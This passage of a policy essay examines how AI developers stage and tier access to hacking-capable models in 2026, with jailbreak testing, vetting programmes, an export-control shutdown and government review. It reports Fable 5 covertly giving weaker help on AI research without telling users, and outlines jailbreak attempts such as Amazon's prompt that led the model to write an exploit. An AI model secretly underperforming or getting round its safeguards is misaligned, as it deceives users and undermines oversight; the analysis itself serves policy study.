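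These sequences have other explanations, though. Rivals had already published larger models by the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, and OpenAI was selling a model with hacking skill similar to Claude Mythos Preview's before Fable 5 appeared. Both companies would have felt pressure to release even if their first stage had attracted nobody. Existing customers also can't be the whole reason that government restrictions end. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that US officials lifted their restrictions on both companies at the end of June, when Fable 5 had been on public sale but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had not.

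Companies have also stopped between stages. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after releasing an earlier Astra, and it paused the long-running model while its own staff were using it. Neither case is a strong test of the objection, because Astra's customers kept the version they had and got a better one within weeks, and the long-running model's users were employees, not customers who could switch to a competitor.

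The more important difference is between declining to take the next step and reversing the last one. A company that cancels an upgrade loses future sales, while one that withdraws a product takes away something its customers depend on. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only when the government ordered it to. A company cannot withdraw open weights once it has published them. The objection is therefore strong for published weights and for hosted models that businesses have built into their work, and fairly weak for a small trial with partners who know that it may end.

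Before it has many customers to disappoint, a company can reduce the pressure to deploy by deciding what evidence would halt a release. If OpenAI had written in February 2019 that evidence of tailored extremist propaganda would halt the release, it would have had to stop after Middlebury's study or explain publicly why it had changed its mind. Anthropic also set no measurable standard for ending its restriction on Claude Mythos Preview, so outsiders could see that the next stage had arrived but could not check whether it was justified.

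## Tiered access

Tiered access lets a developer give users different levels of access for as long as it wants, whereas a staged release eventually gives everyone the same model. Tiered access therefore suits an ability that some people need and others would abuse. It builds on structured access, an idea from Toby Shevlane, who led the 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. In Toh and Jain's summary, the developer keeps control of a model after release by providing its capabilities through a controlled interface.

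A developer with that control can also set different rules for different customers. The model can then keep a hacking skill while the interface limits who can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such systems, but they divide users in different ways.

### How Anthropic makes two products from one model

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The user sees a notice whenever Opus 4.8 takes over. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

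The public therefore gets roughly the hacking ability of an older model. On tests of skills such as exploit development, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept routing the work to that model.

The classifiers on Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but those on Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help. In one test, its newest models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. Gene therapies use viruses of this kind, so the same skill could help design a treatment or a weapon.

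An attacker can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. To detect this, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. It promises not to train on the data and to log each time an employee reads it. Some companies that had relied on Anthropic not keeping their data had to reconsider whether they could use the models, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

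### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the classifiers. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

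Britain's AI Security Institute got further, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That result deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours, because the most dangerous attackers would also be skilled and have much more time. Anthropic accepted that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect an attacker before the attack spread.

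*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the June shutdown in over 99% of cases. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The block rate is therefore reassuring only if Anthropic notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

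### Vetting for Mythos

Project Glasswing's partners were the first to get Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a three-tier programme through which other security professionals can now apply for Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Identity check and a description of the work; target of two days |
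| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Evidence such as staff certifications or a redacted test report; target of two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government; no target |

No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or interference in elections. A security firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs separate approval for each service it sells. Organisations applying for the upper tiers must confirm that they check employees' backgrounds, control the devices their staff use, and require logins that a fake website can't capture. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for much of this, though it asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in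 a public registry.

At the June launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the biology and chemistry blocks lifted and the cybersecurity blocks still in place. A vaccine researcher would then get help with proteins but not with hacking. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

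Some customers get Mythos's results without access to the model. Claude Security, a product for large organisations, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a malicious user can steer a model directly. This arrangement needs less vetting, so it can reach many more defenders. But a list of flaws in someone else's software would still help an attacker, and it is hard to verify who owns code, especially open-source code that anyone can copy.

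### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with identity checks rather than a list of chosen partners. In April, it wrote that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and would automate the checks over time. It also warned that customers who didn't let it see their traffic might face limits on its more permissive models.

By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI demonstrated them with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialists, ran the attack and took control of the test machine.

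In August, OpenAI set up two tiers in Daybreak, its wider programme for security teams. It was responding to complaints from many defenders that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better on some specialised tasks.

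OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

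Blue adds almost nothing on these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol learned in training to refuse them, and removing the filters doesn't change that. But the test covers only the most hazardous work, while Blue is for tasks such as finding flaws and checking patches. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will still often need Red.

GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol differ much less in skill than in what they refuse to do. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test that included writing up the findings and on a harder exploit test with a limited number of steps. Much of the danger in Red therefore comes from an ability that the public model already has but refuses to use, so a jailbreak of the public model would undo much of the separation between tiers.

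To join, people have to verify their identity, agree to limits on what they do and accept monitoring. From September, every individual member also needed a hardware security key, a small device that stops anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. OpenAI added further restrictions in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical". Only selected Red customers got it at first, and API requests had to come from approved networks by default, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI also monitors whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer is authorised to do.

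### What defenders gain

The best argument for tiered access is that it gives defenders a head start, and the newest results suggest that they will need one with each new model, because a browser that is safe against current models may not be safe against the next ones. An engineer on Mozilla's Firefox browser says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity.

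GPT-6 Cyber also helped build exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A criminal group could afford that, so it is valuable for the kernel's maintainers to get the results first.

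Tiers also reduce the harm that filters do to legitimate experts. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes Claude refusing to help look for patterns in new settings for git, a program that records changes to code. Verification can fix such cases quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) hit a block in the morning and had approval by the afternoon, though approval that fast leaves little time to examine an application closely.

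### False positives

The filters inconvenience people without approval, some more than others. If 5% of sessions trigger a classifier and one in 10,000 is malicious, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions are innocent, even if the classifier catches every malicious one. This may be acceptable if the blocked attack would have been very harmful, but the wrongly blocked users are mostly biologists, doctors and security workers. A developer in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, reported that most prompts for a security application were refused, which made Opus 4.8 nearly unusable.

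Anthropic has since narrowed its filters. With Fable 5.1, interventions on medical and biological questions fell by 85%, and some users could expect about 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Fable 5.2 cut the remaining biology blocks by about 40% and cybersecurity blocks by about 60%. If those reductions compound, Anthropic removed about 91% of the original biology blocks and 84% of the cybersecurity blocks in five months, though the true figures may differ because it measured the two releases on different users. The size of the drop suggests that most of the original blocks did little for safety.

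### Small defenders and distant countries

Vetting favours people who already have credentials. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access from Anthropic only if it is at least a year old and has two certified testers. An independent researcher can't get that tier, however good their record. Similarly, an employee replied in the forum thread on Cursor that verification through the tool would come to enterprise customers first.

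Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". This probably understates the effect of Project Glasswing, since a patch from one of those organisations can protect millions of its customers. But it does apply to a company that writes its own software and is not in the programme. Some researchers complain that even approved defenders in Daybreak Blue are worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards.

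The companies have responded partly with subsidies. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI later committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise access for organisations such as local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* adds training and technical help, which may matter more than the discount, because a water utility with no security staff, for example, gains little from finding flaws it can't fix.

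National borders also limit access. Project Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries by June, but the US government's order that month barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some members of the programme could still use the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine, citing Bloomberg. Membership therefore protected some organisations from a decision that cut off everyone else. G7 leaders later discussed a framework that would give trusted partners access to advanced American models, according to VPN Central, citing Reuters. This would make access more predictable for America's allies and the exclusion of other countries more formal.

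### Concentration of power

Even a tier system with fair admission rules would leave a few companies and agencies deciding who can use the most capable AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes this objection. Like Uren, it argues that restrictions gain little time, and it adds that they divert money and attention from patching software and strengthening infrastructure. Countries that see the United States withdraw a model at will may turn to Chinese models instead. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview because it was the first model of its kind, but warns that less scrupulous companies could use it as a precedent.

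Tiered access and resilience are less opposed than the essay implies, since Project Glasswing's partners used their early access for the kind of patching the essay wants governments to fund. The essay is more persuasive on funding, noting that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the federal agency responsible for cybersecurity while officials were tightening control of models.

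Fable 5's original limits on AI research show how a company could abuse the power to sort requests. At launch, the model gave deliberately weaker help with building highly capable AI without telling users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. After developers responded angrily, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model now declines such requests openly or passes them to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* still objects that this hinders Anthropic's competitors, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build rival products.

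Limiting distillation is easier to defend, because a copy of Fable 5 could circulate without its safeguards. But the same limit protects Anthropic's sales. Even with a notice, a customer may not be able to tell whether a restriction is there for safety or for commercial reasons. An outside examiner with access to the classifiers and the reasons for them would have a better chance.

### Leaks

Restricting a model to approved organisations also fails if someone else uses their access. Press reports in 2026 described unauthorised people reaching Mythos through a contractor. Contractors are a weak point because a company can pass every check and still give a login to someone neither it nor the developer has vetted.

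The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each one has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anyone running a programme with thousands of users should assume that unauthorised people will gain access to some accounts.

The upper tiers limit the number of users and require devices that the organisation controls, so that a leak is easier to contain. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace there loses the special access until the number of users falls back within the limit.

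### Who chooses the users

Anthropic chose the first 50 or so organisations itself. When it tried to add more, the White House objected, according to Westword. Anthropic did expand the programme to about 200 partners in early June, and it has since described further expansion as a joint effort with the US government. Officials now help review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic publishes what applicants must show, but not what would lead the government to reject an application.

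OpenAI's practice has moved closer to Anthropic's than its criticism in April suggested. Anyone can apply to Daybreak, and thousands of security professionals belong to it, but OpenAI picked the first users of GPT-6 Cyber from its Red customers. Objective rules work for checking whether a person has a passport or a company exists, but less well for deciding which legitimate security firm should be first to get a model rated "Critical".

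Toh and Jain would take these decisions away from developers. They propose that regulators, such as national AI safety institutes, run three tiers for all AI systems:

- AI for Learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users, and could include open weights.
- AI for Exploration would require registration, with stricter identity checks and monitoring for more capable systems.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organisations, with a record of every use.

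An independent body would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. A weak model that controlled a power station would therefore go in the top tier, and a developer couldn't move a powerful model to a lower tier by calling it educational. A standards body would publish common criteria for use across countries, as one does for internet protocols.

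This would remove a conflict of interest, since the regulator wouldn't earn money from widening access. But the proposal sorts whole systems into tiers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sort requests and users. As a frontier model, Fable 5 would belong in the top tier. Better safeguards could get it the broadest access that tier allows, but couldn't move it to a lower one. Read literally, the rules would bar ordinary customers from a model whose safeguards affect fewer than one session in 20. Regulators could fix this by rating each combination of model and safeguards, though they would then have to evaluate every change to a classifier.

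Public control also wouldn't settle the objection about power. The White House has already tried to limit the list of Mythos users, and the Stimson Center worries that governments can use safety measures to punish companies they dislike. A regulator would need published criteria and a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

### Whether tiers lower or raise deployment pressure

Tiered access can remove one of the better reasons for a hasty general release, which is that defenders need the model immediately to protect themselves. That reason no longer applies if hospitals and browser makers already have it. But tiers also make a launch easier to approve, because managers can point out that the dangerous capabilities remain restricted.

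Which effect dominates depends on what the company would have done without tiers. Suppose a general release is worth 100 to a company. A tiered release is worth 90 and does a quarter of the harm. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it makes these choices:

| Expected harm of a full release | Choice without tiers | Choice with tiers | Effect on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Full release | Tiered release | Falls from 40 to 10 |
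| 200 | No release | Tiered release | Rises from 0 to 50 |
| 400 | No release | No release | None |

In the middle row, tiers lead the company to release a dangerous model, but the release is still worthwhile because it yields 90 and does 50 in harm. A tiered release can do more harm than good if the company pays for only a quarter of the harm. If the expected harm from a full release were 480, the company would withhold the model without tiers. With tiers, it would release the model, which would yield 90 and do 120 in harm. The company would pay 30 of that and gain 60, while society as a whole would lose 30.

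Fable 5 probably belongs in the middle row. Anthropic had said it wouldn't open Mythos-level abilities to everyone without strong safeguards, so the classifiers made the June launch possible. Boehm thought competition partly drove the launch, because "being first to put a model like this in the market matters". GPT-5.3-Codex seems closer to the first row. OpenAI might well have released it with weaker safeguards if it had lacked classifiers to send risky requests elsewhere.

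Once a model is released to some customers, those without access complain. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to Daybreak participants, the users with the most urgent need, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were angry. Sam Altman apologised within hours for the "messy rollout" and promised to get the model to everyone quickly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Some of the anger, though, came from OpenAI having led subscribers to expect access at launch.

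Customers have also pushed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards. After complaints, it cut the number of blocks and softened its rule on keeping data for 30 days. A new system will let business customers store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until that system is ready. For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up a record it had considered important for detecting slow attacks. By contrast, it says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's despite the fall in blocks. If so, better classifiers explain the fall.

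The pressure to release the hazardous skills has been much weaker. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing for the public, seven months after Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview. Professionals who need those abilities can apply for access, so they have less reason to demand it for everyone.

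## Review by governments and outside evaluators before release

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets which version of a model, unless a government objects. Sharing that decision with outsiders would involve people who earn nothing from a launch, but they would need the means to hold a model back.

Government review before release needs a trigger, meaning a rule that settles which models must be reviewed, or developers could refuse testing. Officials need access to the model so that they don't have to rely on the developer's word for what it can do. They also need enough time, and outside testers already complain of getting days where they once had weeks. They need criteria set in advance, such as how much hacking skill makes a model too dangerous to sell. They need the power to stop a sale, or the developer can ignore their advice. Developers need a way to appeal, or decisions that officials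 made by mistake or for reasons unrelated to safety will stand.

### What the existing rules provide

None of the main schemes in the United States, Britain and the European Union provides all of this.

| Scheme | Trigger | Access to the model | Time before release | Criteria | Power to stop | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American testing institutes | The developer agrees | Whatever the developer grants | Whatever the launch date leaves | None for release | None | Not needed |
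| Executive Order 14409, signed June 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) decides that a model's hacking skill passes a threshold | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Classified | None | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | None | None | The developer's own published framework | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Courts |
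| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | None | None | The developer's own published framework | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Courts |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The Commission can demand it | None | A duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the code spells out | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | EU courts |

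Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models because developers let them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American lawmakers, reports that earlier agreements gave the US government access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements didn't cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing the results. A bad result can embarrass a company into changing its plans, but it can't force the company to cancel a launch. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 even though the British institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

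President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the director of the NSA to use classified hacking tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. If the order had existed in the spring, officials could have begun testing Mythos Preview on 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic announced its partners. The order also bars the government from using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

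The 30 days seem to have come from bargaining more than from any estimate of how long a thorough test takes. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that Trump planned to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, while the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff favoured the voluntary first look that Trump approved.

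California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell state officials about serious incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that officials who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore makes companies disclose evidence and lets the government check it. This evidence could be very informative to a future reviewer, but no California official can order a company to delay a release. New York and Illinois have laws that take the same approach.

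The EU comes closest to a binding review. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the AI Act's timetable the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice send the Commission a safety report by the time they launch a model in Europe, and normally bring in independent evaluators, but they don't have to wait for the Commission's response before launching. The Commission can therefore act against a dangerous model only once people are using it, which is too late if the developer has released the weights openly. None of these schemes fully covers models that companies use only internally.

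The European and state laws use computing power as the trigger because developers can measure it and predict it before training starts. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it is only a rough screen. A company can stay just under the threshold, more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and further training that uses little computing can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. De Mooy would keep a simple public trigger but add tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on later changes to a model.

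### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. According to the company, the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

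The Commerce Department had issued the order under export controls, which usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The executive order of 2 June, which promised no compulsory licensing, had not changed agencies' existing legal powers.

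The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. As Anthropic understood it, the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix whatever was wrong with it.

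Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. When it repeated the test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every product with a comparable weakness, no company could launch a frontier model. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process with clear rules. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, so the results need some caution, but the government's case is much harder to assess. In early August, five Democratic senators were still questioning the basis for the order, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on American AI policy.

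Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says Amazon's researchers got into the margin without reaching anything dangerous. A wider margin creates more ways to bypass safeguards harmlessly, so if officials treat every bypass as grounds for a shutdown, a cautious developer is worse off than one that blocks less.

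Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique shows why the scale needs more work. By Anthropic's account, it would score low on the first two criteria, but it could score high on the others because a simple request to fix a program sounds easy to use and discover. Anthropic's outline didn't explain how to combine the scores, so an official who cared most about ease would reach a different answer from one who cared most about capability.

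Anthropic's representatives spent much of June arguing their case in Washington, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and no formal appeal led to the models' return. On 26 June, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). His use of "approve" was at odds with the government's disclaimer of licensing four weeks earlier.

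Anthropic made several concessions to bring the models back. It trained the classifier that now blocks Amazon's technique, and accepted that the classifier would interrupt ordinary coding work more often. It agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also offered officials early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The Commerce Department can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises or if circumstances change, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Because a change in circumstances is enough, officials have nearly as much freedom as they had in June.

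Politics may have affected the order, though nobody has shown that it did. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which could explain an abrupt order even from officials with no grudge against the company. Some outlets attribute the order's reversal to industry complaints and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web notes that this is analysis, with no official confirmation.

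### GPT-5.6's restricted preview

The government intervened with OpenAI two weeks after it did with Anthropic, and OpenAI had more warning. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

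On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not that officials would vet each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In practice, OpenAI was unlikely to admit a customer officials objected to.

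OpenAI's own rules didn't require such limits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it had found bugs and parts of an exploit but hadn't built a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical". OpenAI still agreed to the limits because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. It objected to making the process permanent, arguing that the process kept the best tools from defenders and other legitimate users. A short delay did little harm, since vetted defenders still had GPT-5.5-Cyber, but a longer one would do more.

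During the preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* dates the public launch to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman had told staff in June that he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", so the review ended about when OpenAI had hoped. No public report identifies a flaw that the tests found or a safeguard that OpenAI changed because of them, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was safe or the testers ran out of time.

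Even the length of the review is unclear. Under the executive order's text, the 30 days end when partners get the model, so the month of earlier meetings took up roughly the whole period. Engadget describes the 30 days as ending at the public launch, in which case officials overran by about two weeks.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme Trump had ordered. On 3 August, the White House announced that the scheme was ready but declined to publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, noted that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself wasn't. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. The public still hadn't seen the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

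At a meeting on 4 August, officials told representatives of more than ten companies that the administration wouldn't ask for tests of open-weight models for the time being, 高 reports. Nobody outside the meeting could be sure the text was final, since the participants were still discussing whether to meet again. Leaving out open weights is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a review before release is the last chance to prevent harm. The exemption makes more sense politically, since Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early restrictions on open models, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer.

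Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the scheme was voluntary mainly in name, because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The June order against Anthropic, whose model officials distrusted, supports that view, and companies know about it when they decide whether to volunteer their next model.

In September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner, which is the dependence Alfour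 criticised.

### Whether review relieves commercial pressure

A company that delays a launch by itself may lose customers to a rival. If everyone has to wait for a compulsory 30-day review, two companies that were two weeks apart before it are still two weeks apart after it, and neither gains by skipping tests. Reviewers who own no shares in the company can also report a dangerous ability without worrying about lost sales. This is the best argument for outside review, and voluntary promises can't replace it because they put the most careful companies at a disadvantage.

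Some developers would still escape the wait. Epoch AI thinks open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of that gap, and the 90 days in the May draft would have used nearly half. American companies could probably tolerate the shorter review even if no foreign developer joined them.

Governments also have reasons to hurry. In his order, Trump describes American dominance in AI as a goal and promises to deploy the best technology rapidly. A reviewer working toward those goals may feel the same pressure to release a model as a company's managers do, especially when a leading American model is off the market and Chinese companies are offering cheaper ones.

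A review can also make a launch easier to justify. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that their models have completed the government's 30-day check. Lutnick's statement about Fable 5 could already be used this way, although officials published neither their tests nor the standard they applied. A passed test could act most strongly as permission to release when it comes from a government, because customers trust a government's approval more than a company's. Using approval this way would do harm if the tests were shallow, and some good if they were thorough enough to deserve that trust.

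### Discretion without criteria

De Mooy accepts that governments should review models with advanced hacking skills before release, but objects that an official with no published thresholds, deadlines or duty to give reasons can treat companies according to their relationship with the White House. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime", quoted in Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The government also helped decide which organisations got GPT-5.6 early, and early access to a powerful model is worth money. De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations have approval, and no one has published the officials' reasons for choosing them.

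The evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. OpenAI got a month of meetings and a polite request, while Anthropic got a letter late on a Friday. But the government restricted both companies' models and lifted both restrictions within three weeks, which doesn't look like an attempt to ruin one of them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thinks open hostility with an administration able to switch off its models could have interfered with the sale. A company in that position has a reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety, which may be a greater and less visible danger than unequal treatment.

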